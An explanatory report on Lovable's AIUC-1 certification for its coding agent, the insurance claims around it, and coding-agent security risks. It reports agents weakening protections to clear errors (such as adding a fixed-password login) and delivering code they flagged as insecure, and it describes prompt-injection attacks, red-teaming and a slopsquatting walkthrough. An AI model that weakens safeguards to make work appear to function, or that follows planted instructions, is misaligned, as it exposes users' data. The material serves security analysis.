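# Lovable's AIUC-1 certification and Lloyd's-backed insurance for AI coding agents

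## What was certified, when, and by whom?

Lovable is a Swedish company whose AI agent builds web applications from plain-language requests. On 22 July 2026 it announced that it was the first coding agent platform to be certified under AIUC-1, a security, safety and reliability standard for AI agents. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also arranges insurance for agents that meet it. The certification became widely known in August, when the technology news site The Next Web reported that customers of a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London.

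AIUC offers both certification, which shows buyers that somebody checked a product, and insurance, which pays if the product fails anyway. This combination is unusual, and Lovable's case is easier to follow if the two are kept separate.

### Lovable and its coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and acts on it with some autonomy, by running it, changing a database or putting an application online. A chatbot can also write code, but a person has to copy it out and decide what to do with it. Lovable (2026) made the same distinction in its announcement, saying that a coding agent's code touches production infrastructure (the live systems that real users depend on), handles real people's data and runs unattended.

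Lovable's users describe an app in a chat window, try it in a live preview and ask for changes. AI Engineer's *Lovable*, a profile of the company, says that users get editable source code and that Lovable hosts the apps they publish. Lovable also offers a built-in back end (the part of an app that visitors never see) with a database, file storage and user sign-in. A team with its own engineers can sync the code with a service such as GitHub and deploy it through its own systems, but it must move its data off Lovable's back end separately. Everyone else relies on Lovable for the agent, the database and the hosting.

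Anton Osika and Fabian Hedin founded the company in 2023. Osika had earlier released GPT Engineer, a free command-line tool that asked clarifying questions about a software idea and then generated the code for it. The commercial version ran in a browser and was for people with no programming background. It launched publicly under the name Lovable in November 2024.

Lovable's main users are still non-technical people, who make up 80% of its builders according to the company's own figure (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*). Few of them can be expected to spot a flaw in the agent's code, so they depend on whatever checks the platform runs.

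Lovable has grown very quickly, by its own figures. In June 2026 it had 146 staff and $500 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions). Hedin put revenue at $600 million in September (Constantin, 2026, *Now you can have an agent navigate it*). In November Elena Verna, who is responsible for growth at Lovable, reported revenue of "over $600 million" and 1.2 million new projects a week in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026). The last two revenue figures are too round to show how much the company grew between September and November. Lovable also reported in November that users had created 70 million projects since launch.

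Lovable raised $400 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $13.3 billion, double its valuation the previous December, according to Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026). ("Vibe coding" means making software by describing it to an AI system.) Lovable reported in *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) that its users include employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

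That last number does not show that employers have approved the product. According to Constantin, Hedin told his audience in September that staff had often found it by themselves. Approval normally involves a review by procurement and security staff, who can use Lovable's certification as evidence.

### AIUC and its standard

AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) introduced its three founders. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, had been the first product and go-to-market hire at the AI company Anthropic. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani had led insurance work as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and then been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, led a $15 million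 seed round through his firm NFDG. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested.

A year later, on 22 September 2026, Mark Neely, a technology and AI governance adviser in Sydney, wrote in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC "has raised $40 million" (Neely, 2026). The figure is second-hand, from an interview with Kvist published by Latent.Space. Neely did not say whether it was a new round or a total that included the original $15 million, so it would be a mistake to add the two figures.

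AIUC set out to build what Kvist called "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a report in which an independent auditor examines a service company's general security controls, such as who can reach customer data and how the company responds to incidents. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, governs it. Companies often call it a certification, although it is formally an auditor's report and not a certificate. Large customers commonly ask for one before they share sensitive data with a supplier. Kvist complained to VentureBeat that SOC 2 leaves out everything particular to AI: what happens to training data, what an agent does when it makes things up, and what it does with the outside software it can operate.

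AIUC-1 is a certification intended to fill that gap. In a certification, someone other than the applicant compares a product or organisation with a published standard, and a certifying body then confirms that it met the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit that keeps a public registry of security assessments, describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product". Lovable's certificate therefore covers its agent but not the millions of apps people have made with it, so buyers of those apps still have to ask about each one.

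The other difference from SOC 2 is that testers try to make the agent misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. Kvist told VentureBeat that testers of a customer-service agent, for example, try thousands of times to get a refund they don't deserve, provoke a racist remark or obtain another customer's data. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Kenneth Moras of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, says a tester might, for example, ask a coding agent to write insecure code, expose a secret (a password, key or token that opens a system), or take an action it ought to refuse.

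AIUC wrote the standard with input from Stanford, MIT, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (Gustafsson, 2026), Lovable's notice to its user community, also lists the law firm Orrick as a contributor. Neither of Lovable's notices describes these organisations as having examined Lovable. Gustafsson wrote that an "accredited, independent auditor" did so, meaning a firm that AIUC has approved to collect evidence and report on an applicant. Neither notice names the firm. (Cursor's auditor was Schellman, an established assessment company.) According to Gustafsson, the process covered 75 agent risks and 51 requirements, and Lovable must pass new tests every quarter to keep the certificate.

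### From white paper to press report

The first documented step came in May 2026, when Lovable published a white paper announcing a planned audit against AIUC-1. Lovable did not yet have a certificate.

Lovable announced the certification on 22 July in two short notices, one on its blog and one for its user community. The company used the word "today" in the blog post, so this report treats 22 July as the date the certification became public. In the same post, Lovable referred readers to the white paper for an explanation of how it meets each requirement.

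Press coverage came later. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* had appeared by 11 August. It presents the certification as new, without the July date, alongside two other Lovable announcements about security pages and account permissions for apps. It also describes Lovable as still in talks to raise money at a valuation of $13.2 billion. On 12 August the company announced that it had completed the funding round and listed the certification among its achievements since December. Anyone relying on the news from those two days would naturally date the certification to August, about three weeks late.

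Lovable did not mention insurance in either of its notices of 22 July, but The Next Web reported that customers using a certified agent "are insured, through Lloyd’s of London", against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent.

Those two accounts are compatible, since a company may hold a policy without advertising it. But AIUC's general offer of insurance doesn't show that Lovable bought a policy, and a reader could easily mistake the press report for evidence that it did. Another AIUC customer, the AI voice agent company ElevenLabs, announced that it had gone live with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Lovable's silence doesn't prove that it has no policy, though insurance would have been an obvious thing to mention when trying to win over cautious corporate buyers.

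Lloyd's is a London insurance market, not an insurer. Investors put capital into separate groups called syndicates. Each syndicate's underwriters decide which risks to accept and at what price, and brokers bring them the business. Several syndicates can share one policy. Saying that a risk is insured "through Lloyd's" therefore identifies the market where it was placed, but not the risk carrier, which is the insurer or syndicate whose capital would pay a claim. The Next Web did not name any risk carrier.

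In 2025, Kvist told VentureBeat that the policies would be "backed by the balance sheets of the big insurers", with AIUC using its test results to set the price. The article also describes AIUC as the body that "underwrites the risk", which could suggest instead that the start-up would pay claims out of its own funds.

### How far "first" goes

Lovable had to limit its claim to coding agent platforms, because other kinds of agent had the certificate before it. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) records an AIUC-1 entry dated 22 July 2025 for Ada, which makes customer-service agents. That was exactly a year before Lovable's announcement and one day before AIUC's public launch.

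According to one secondary account, in 2025 AIUC certified an agent from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, as well as Ada's agent. If that is right, Lovable was not the first certified coding agent in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

Reporting from the time of AIUC's launch gives the account only weak support. VentureBeat wrote that AIUC "works with" Ada and Cognition to unlock sales that had stalled because large customers did not trust the agents. Kvist gave one example, saying that the results of AIUC's independent tests helped Ada win a contract with a large social media company. Goldman, who interviewed Kvist for Fortune, named no customers. Under third-party audits, Cognition's security documentation lists a SOC 2 Type II certification from September 2024 but not AIUC-1. Type II means that the auditor checked how the controls worked over a period. The omission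 of AIUC-1 is modest evidence, since the company directs readers to a separate trust centre for details.

So there is good reason to believe that AIUC worked with Cognition in 2025, but no comparable reason to believe that it issued Cognition a certificate. Most likely, someone repeating the claim changed "works with" to "certified". The mistake is easy to understand because the same sentence also named Ada, which was certified, according to its registry entry.

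Even if Cognition was certified earlier, Lovable could also have been the first to pass the requirements written for coding agents. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Ada's entry is for version 1.0, and an agent certified in the summer of 2025 was presumably tested against that version too. Moras explained that by the time Cursor earned its certificate, the standard had requirements specific to coding agents, in areas such as protecting secrets and generating secure code. This reading of "first" is an interpretation. Lovable did not put the claim that way in either notice, and it did not state which version of the standard it had met.

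Cursor is less of a problem for Lovable's claim. It had announced its certification by mid-August 2026, and Moras did not claim that it was first. The evidence is consistent with Lovable's claim as worded, though its lead over the next coding agent was probably short. The two products also serve different users. Cursor's agents work inside a code editor, where a programmer can read what they produce, while four in five of Lovable's builders have no technical background.

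## What goes wrong when an AI agent writes and runs code?

A coding agent can do harm in four main ways. It can write code that does what the user asked but lets an intruder in. It can leave a secret where strangers will find it. It can install a software package that an attacker has published under a name the AI model made up. And it can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, and use its tools to harm its user. AIUC's catalogue of agent risks is far longer, but these four are the most relevant to coding agents.

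Researchers have measured on a large scale how often AI-generated code is insecure or refers to packages that don't exist. There is less evidence on prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to manipulate an agent, and most of it comes from demonstrations.

### Insecure code that works as asked

The same feature can usually be written safely or unsafely, and both versions behave identically in normal use. Someone who asks for a feature tries it, sees that it works and moves on. The flaw in an unsafe version matters only when somebody sends the app input that no ordinary user would.

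*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which coding agents had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. An agent running the Chinese model Kimi-K3 used the standard loader, which creates whatever program objects the uploaded text names. This is a common way for attackers to take over a server. The agent had written 33 checks of its own, and the feature passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. Agents running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted loader and passed both sets of tests.

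Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, repeatedly tests how often models choose an unsafe way to write code. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks the company wrote, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw. Each task is an unfinished function with a comment saying what it should do. The model completes the function with no prompting about security, and Veracode's own scanner then examines the result.

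The company's 2026 study covered more than 100 models. Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, reported that on average 56% of the answers were secure and 44% contained a flaw, although nearly all of them compiled. GPT-5.5 did best in the summer round, at 68%. Large models were barely safer than small ones (53% against 51%). Models that reason before answering did a little better than the others, at 56% against 51%. The results varied far more by type of flaw:

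| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Secure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break encryption that relies on an outdated method | 87% |
| SQL injection | Slip database commands into a form field | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant a script that runs in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the app's own records | 12% |

Veracode attributes the split to how much code the model has to keep track of. An unsafe database query is visible on a single line, but to prevent cross-site scripting, the model must trace a visitor's text through several functions, and perhaps several files, to the page where it appears.

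The 44% therefore depends heavily on which four flaws Veracode picked. (A plain average of the four rates in the table is 49% secure, so the 56% probably covers a different set of models.) Veracode also has a commercial interest in the finding. In *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, SamHouston (2026) wrote on Veracode's behalf that switching models would not solve the problem and that the remedy was to scan AI-written code, which Veracode sells as a service. This kind of scanner also doesn't run the code, so it can flag a weakness that nobody could exploit.

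Academic benchmarks avoid that last problem by testing the finished program. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks based on past security fixes in real projects. More than 70% of the agents' working solutions had an exploitable flaw.

Wu and colleagues tested agents more broadly, starting from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. They turned each into three tasks: writing a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the feature worked and then replayed an attack against the running program. The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code, at 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 89.1% of the tasks but only 24.7% securely, so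 about 72% of its working code was open to attack. That share is close to the SusVibes result from a year earlier.

Every task is set at a spot where a real project once had a serious flaw, and the team deliberately favoured hard cases, so these figures don't describe ordinary code. The differences between types of flaw are more useful for judging a platform like Lovable. Across the six agents, 34% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors were working and secure, compared with 18% for access control (deciding who may do what) and below 1% for tasks that required the app to withhold data. A missing length check is visible in the code itself, but the code doesn't show who should see a customer's address unless somebody has written that down.

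The researchers then added one sentence to every task, telling the agent to avoid any plausible vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. Even with the reminder, the agents almost never withheld the data they should have.

Benchmarks don't show how secure published apps are. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 live web apps written almost entirely by AI, using either Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI auditors searched the code for flaws, and two researchers checked each remaining candidate against the live site. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. Of the 200 apps, 91% had at least one flaw and 64% had broken access control. The main findings held for both Lovable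 and Claude Code projects. All the apps came from public code on GitHub, though, so a company's private Lovable app could be more or less secure.

Fifty-five percent of the flaws broke a security rule that nobody had stated, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 8% appeared when the agent cleared an error by weakening a protection. In one app, the agent dealt with a sign-in error by adding a second way to log in with a fixed username and password.

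Deng and colleagues also recreated the conditions that had led to 70 of the flaws and had an agent repeat each task three times in each of eight set-ups. With a short request like one a non-expert would write, the flaw recurred in 26% of runs. When the request also said the code should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11%. With detailed technical instructions, it rose to 46%, apparently because the agent followed them more literally. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had noted the risk while working but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning instead of a fix.

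### Leaked secrets

Apps need secrets to use other services. An app that summarises documents with an OpenAI model has to send OpenAI a key, and OpenAI bills the key's owner for whatever anyone does with it. The key belongs on a server, where visitors cannot see it. Browsers download all the code for the visible part of a web app, so anyone can find a key placed there, even if the code disguises it.

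Coding agents can expose secrets, sometimes because their instructions tell them to. Deng and colleagues found a project in which the agent followed instructions to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which swaps each letter for one slightly further along the alphabet, and publish it with the code. Another app kept access tokens in the browser after converting them to base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. According to a comment in the code, this was for a quick demo.

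Publishing a project's files can also expose secrets. In one case an agent wrote a copy of the database into the project folder, assuming the user would exclude it before publishing the code. The user published everything on GitHub, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Deng and colleagues attribute 72 of the flaws, about 6%, to security steps the agent left to the user. An experienced developer would take many of these steps out of habit, but someone who has never programmed has no reason to know they exist.

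People also paste passwords and keys into the chat when they ask an agent for help. If the platform stores those conversations, anyone who gains access to the chat history can read those secrets. Lovable had trouble with this in 2026.

### Invented package names

Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

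Language models sometimes name a package that does not exist. By itself that only causes an error, but Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sets out how an attacker can exploit it, in a technique called slopsquatting:

1. The attacker puts many coding questions to a model and collects the package names it invents.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
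3. Somebody else asks the same model, or a similar one, for code, and the same name comes up.
4. The installation tool finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package.
5. The attacker's code runs on the victim's system.

A coding agent can run the installation command itself, before anyone has had a chance to look up an unfamiliar name.

Registering an invented package name works as an attack only if models repeat the name, and they often do. The main study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The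 same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and the one open model no longer stood out. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies.

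Few attackers seem to have taken the opportunity so far. Only 25 of 2,282 invented package names had an owner about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it.

People do install packages under names that AI models invent. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that in early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept suggesting, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems rather than people following a model's advice.

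*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Churilov, 2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved package information cut that to 11.5%. An agent that can search a package registry could make a similar check, but the paper did not test such agents. Spracklen and colleagues also point out that looking up a package does not help once an attacker has registered the invented name.

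None of these studies tested Lovable's agent. Hallucinations of any kind also explain few of the flaws in finished apps, because most hallucinations break the app and someone corrects them. Deng and colleagues attributed only 13 of their 1,186 flaws to hallucinations. That casts doubt on the claim in The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) that 91.5% of AI-built apps have a flaw traceable to an AI hallucination. The article does not name the assessment behind that figure.

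### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from instructions in a document. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in a shared project. The agent reads them while carrying out an ordinary request, treats them as part of the task and follows them.

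Planted text may cause nothing worse than a bad answer from a simple chatbot. But a coding agent may have database credentials and permission to publish an app, so an attacker could use planted text to tell it to copy the customer table to another address or add a hidden administrator account to the app's next version.

The Next Web describes two demonstrations of attacks on coding agents. In the first, researchers at the security company Pillar Security hid instructions in configuration files that the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. Developers use these files to tell the assistant how to write code for a project, so one hidden line can affect everything the assistant produces there. In the second, in March 2026, an attack called Agent Commander showed that injected text could turn coding agents into remotely controlled tools for delivering malware. The demonstrations prove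 that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed against agents in everyday use.

The Caesar cipher case supports the same conclusion, although no attacker was involved. The agent published a key because it followed an instruction in a project file. Anyone able to edit that file could have given the agent more harmful instructions.

### How one missing rule exposes a whole database

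Lovable's known incidents before its certification were failures to control who could see what, and the best documented one involved a missing rule in the database. None involved prompt injection or an invented package.

Suppose a physiotherapist asks Lovable for a booking site. The agent builds pages that run in each patient's browser and stores the bookings with Supabase, a hosted database service. After a week, the appointments table looks like this:

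| id | user_id | patient | reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana | Ana | Knee injury |
| 2 | ben | Ben | Back pain |
| 3 | cleo | Cleo | Recovery from surgery |

When Ana signs in, her browser sends the database a request equivalent to this:

```
SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE user_id = 'ana';
```

The request carries a public key that identifies the app. Every visitor's browser needs this key, so it cannot be secret, and Supabase does not intend it to be. Ana sees only her own booking. The physiotherapist tries the site with two accounts and finds nothing wrong.

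Now a stranger opens the site. Every major browser has built-in tools that display the requests a page sends, and the stranger uses them to copy the key and the database's address. The stranger then sends the request again without its last part:

```
SELECT * FROM appointments;
```

The key and the query are both valid, and nothing restricts who may read which row, so the database returns all three rows. Only the condition after `WHERE` kept the bookings apart. The browser supplied that condition, so anyone who controls the browser can leave it out without guessing a password or breaking any encryption.

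The protection has to be in the database, where a visitor cannot remove it. Row-level security does this. Adapted to the booking site, the commands that Pluto Security's *CVE-2025-48757* recommends are:

```
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "read own bookings" ON appointments
  FOR SELECT USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The `ALTER TABLE` command blocks ordinary visitors from the table unless a policy lets them in. The policy lets signed-in visitors read only the rows whose `user_id` matches their identity, which the database takes from the proof of sign-in and not from the wording of the request. The shortened query therefore returns nothing to a stranger who has not signed in, and only row 1 to Ana. The policy covers only reading, so the site needs another one before patients can make bookings.

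A badly written policy can undo all of this. If its condition is `true`, every visitor can read every row again. An agent might write that condition to clear the errors that appear when the table closes, and the site would then appear to work normally. An automated check that only tests whether the table has a policy would also miss the problem.

### Lovable's record before certification

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival coding platform Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) says he changed one request and received the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. He first thought the public key was the problem, then realised that the row-level security rules were missing.

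The next day Palmer and a colleague ran a script over 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, about one in ten, it found 303 web addresses that exposed data, including names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The script looked only at home pages and never signed in, so it probably missed other cases. It may also have counted a few tables that their owners meant to be public. The Next Web reports that row-level security is switched off in about 70% of Lovable apps, but gives no source for the figure.

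By Palmer's account, Lovable denied the Linkable problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and the site, though the site later returned. It acknowledged Palmer's email but never answered it. On 14 April a Palantir engineer, working independently, publicly demonstrated the same flaw by extracting home addresses and the amounts people owed. Ten days later Lovable released a security scanner. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any policy, so a rule of `true` would pass. On 24 May Palmer tested Linkable again and added a record marked as paid without paying.

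Palmer published the findings on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the international catalogue of known software flaws. The same day, Albergotti (2025) reported in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Lovable had failed to fix the flaw months after hearing of it. Independent confirmation matters because Palmer worked for a competitor, but Albergotti's report drew on Palmer's. The Palantir engineer's demonstration does independently confirm that the flaw existed, though not how many apps had it.

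Lovable disputes the entry. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, the company argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and still listed the dispute when last updated in April 2026.

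Lovable may well be right contractually, but the arrangement protects data poorly because Lovable's agent writes the database rules and most of the people responsible for checking them have no technical background. Deng and colleagues identify the same mismatch in AI-built apps generally.

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 flaws, six of them critical, in a teaching app that Lovable had featured on its Discover page. The Next Web reported that the app had more than 100,000 views and exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Its worst flaw was a reversed access check, which let anonymous visitors in and kept signed-in users out. According to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, an attacker could have read personal data, deleted accounts or sent bulk email.

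Khan reported the flaws to Lovable's support team, which closed the ticket without replying. Lovable said publicly that it scans apps before publication and that users must act on the results. Either the scan missed a reversed access check or the app's owner ignored a warning. Neither outlet established which of these happened or reported that anyone had repaired the app.

The flaw reported in April 2026 was in Lovable's own platform, so the company could not argue that customers are responsible for their own apps. On 20 April a researcher using the name @weezerOSINT reported on X that anyone with a free account could open other people's public projects. A visitor could read the source code, any database passwords in it and the owner's full chat history with the agent. In The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026), the researcher describes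 being blocked from a project created that month but getting all the code of an older one by the same developer. Lovable's bug-reporting programme had received the first report of the flaw on 3 March, 48 days before the post on X.

The Next Web reported that thousands of projects were exposed but gave no exact count. One belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit. Its code contained a password that gave access to a database of names, job titles and payment-system customer numbers.

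Lovable first replied that it "did not suffer a data breach" and had only been unclear about what "public" meant. *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reports that the company conceded later that evening that this reply had not properly addressed its mistake. The article also reports the company's statement that enterprise customers had been unable to make new projects public since May 2025.

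In a fuller explanation reported by The Stack, Lovable said that public projects had originally shown both code and chats by design. It started to change this in May 2025, and by December both were private by default. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions, it accidentally made the chats of public projects visible again. HackerOne, which handled the bug reports, closed them because its staff thought the access was intentional.

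Lovable immediately made the chats private again, but that did not resolve everything the researcher had reported, because a password copied by a stranger from a chat or a project's code remains a risk until its owner changes it. The company also cited its SOC 2 Type II report in its defence.

In May, Axios reported in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) that the Israeli security company Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable and three other services. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Axios did not say how many were made with Lovable. Its reporters confirmed several exposures themselves, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and details of clinical trials in Britain. Some apps went offline after their owners heard about the problem.

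Many of these apps probably had no flaw in their code. Red Access told Axios that some of the services made apps public by default, and one of Lovable's competitors replied that a public app is no more a breach than a public web page. That is reasonable when the owner chose to publish the app, but less so when an employee did not know that an internal tool was open to everyone. Lovable complained that it could not check the findings because the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details. It said it was still investigating and had asked Red Access to contact the apps' owners directly. Red Access had also found phishing sites made with Lovable that imitated companies such as Bank of America and FedEx. Lovable said it had begun to take them down.

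## What does AIUC-1 require of a coding agent?

On 15 July 2026, a week before Lovable announced its certificate, AIUC added two requirements to AIUC-1, one for the code an agent writes and one for the passwords and keys it handles. The standard previously had no requirement devoted to either. AIUC attached the full July text to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its 22 July response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

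### Six principles and 51 requirements

AIUC groups its requirements under six principles. Each requirement sets a goal, and its controls are specific measures for reaching it. For example, requirement B010 covers secure code, and its control B010.3 covers the packages the code relies on.

| Principle | Live requirements | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one customer's data away from another |
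| B. Security | 10 | Resisting prompt injection |
| C. Safety | 12 | Preventing harmful or off-topic outputs |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Preventing hallucinations and unsafe use of tools |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Planning for failures and keeping logs |
| F. Society | 2 | Preventing help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm |

These add up to the 51 requirements in Lovable's announcement. The largest group, accountability, consists mostly of plans and records, such as a plan for who takes charge after a breach and a record of where the AI processes data.

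Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside testers to examine the agent every quarter. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations and misuse of tools. Lovable overstated the testing when it wrote that policies, technical measures, operational processes and quarterly red-teaming back "each requirement". Red-teaming doesn't apply to a list of data-processing locations, and for the two society requirements a vendor can rely on test results from the company that made the underlying model.

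The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser also warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy the safety and society requirements. The July text supports this for society but only partly for safety, where three of the twelve requirements call for outside testing.

The two new requirements, A008 and B010, have no outside test of their own, whereas AIUC pairs its requirements on hallucinations and tool use with separate testing requirements. Testers still seem to cover the new areas in practice. Lovable's *Enterprise features July roundup* (2026) lists secure code generation and secrets protection among the risks in its adversarial tests, and Moras reports that Cursor's testers checked whether its agent would generate vulnerable code.

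The number of controls is less clear. The July text lists about 180 separate measures, but AIUC sometimes counts several of them as one control, so the number of controls is lower. For instance, the text lists testing a system before release and getting a manager to approve the results as separate measures, but AIUC's mapping numbers both C002.1. Zeltser writes of "50+ controls", but that is roughly the number of requirements.

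### What an applicant can leave out

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC treats at least five requirements as entirely optional, including those on human review of risky outputs, letting users pause or stop the agent, and quality management. Aguardic, a vendor that writes about compliance with the standard, said that in the version before July, all seven data and privacy requirements were mandatory, while the security requirements were a mix of mandatory and optional. AIUC keeps the current designations in an online registry. The July text does not show whether A008 and B010 are mandatory for every coding agent.

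AIUC divides the measures within a requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". About two-thirds are "shoulds". The "mays" are optional extras. For example, AIUC lists human approval of sensitive actions as a "may" and calls it a supplemental control.

The required controls also depend on the agent's job. CompliancePoint, a compliance consultancy, says an internal agent with little access to data has fewer controls to meet than a customer-service agent that handles sensitive information. The applicant and its auditor use a questionnaire to decide which controls apply. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 never defines "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one. Lovable's agent clearly fits the definition AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board: a system that pursues a goal set by somebody else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy.

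Lovable's announcement lists "sandboxed execution" and "human oversight" among the subjects AIUC-1 covers. Under the standard, however, sandboxing and human approval of dangerous steps are both optional. Lovable may well have both, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone and has to ask.

### The 2026 revisions and Lovable's version

In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged a requirement on approving system changes into E004, which deals with accountability, and one on transparency reports into E017. That left 49 requirements, which matches Aguardic's count and CompliancePoint's list. AIUC later added A008 and B010, bringing the total back to 51.

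By July AIUC had also reworded several older requirements to suit agents. In CompliancePoint's list, the limits on data access depend on the user's role and the context, and the July version adds the agent's role. The logging requirement now refers to "agent outputs" instead of "model outputs". A requirement on choosing a cloud provider is now about documenting how the company secures stored data.

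Lovable did not say which version its auditor used. Gustafsson wrote that the auditor had reviewed all 51 requirements. That number fits the July text, but it is weak evidence because the standard probably also had 51 requirements before the mergers. Lovable's description of the contents is more useful because it mentions "secrets management and secure code generation defaults", which match A008 and B010 and have no counterpart in CompliancePoint's earlier list.

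Lovable announced its certificate one week after the July revision, but CompliancePoint estimates that certification takes five to ten weeks for an organisation that already has AI governance in place. If the auditor used the July text, most of the work must have come before publication, presumably with a draft. That is plausible, since AIUC and Lovable had been working together on a white paper in the spring. The auditor could instead have used the previous version while AIUC tested the new areas separately. Gustafsson's account makes it more likely that the auditor used the July text.

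A buyer could settle this by asking Lovable for the version number. On the day of Lovable's announcement, AIUC suggested to the Financial Stability Board that an assurance record identify the version of the criteria, the configuration covered, and the date and scope of testing. Neither of Lovable's notices gives any of these.

The version of AIUC-1 will also change while the certificate is valid. AIUC scheduled its next revision for 15 October, about a week before Lovable's first quarterly retest would have been due. Moras expects each new evaluation of Cursor to be harder as the standard develops. If AIUC treats Lovable the same way, a buyer needs to know which version was used for the latest retest as well as for the original audit.

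### Secrets: A008

A008 has three "shoulds", which follow a secret through the platform:

1. The vendor detects secrets that users paste into the chat, then warns the user, declines to store the secret or alerts whoever runs the agent.
2. It keeps secrets out of the code the agent writes, for example by having the code refer to a secret stored elsewhere, or by scanning finished files and blocking any that contain one.
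3. It stores the secrets that the agent needs for connected services in a dedicated, encrypted system, and ideally fetches each one only at the moment of use.

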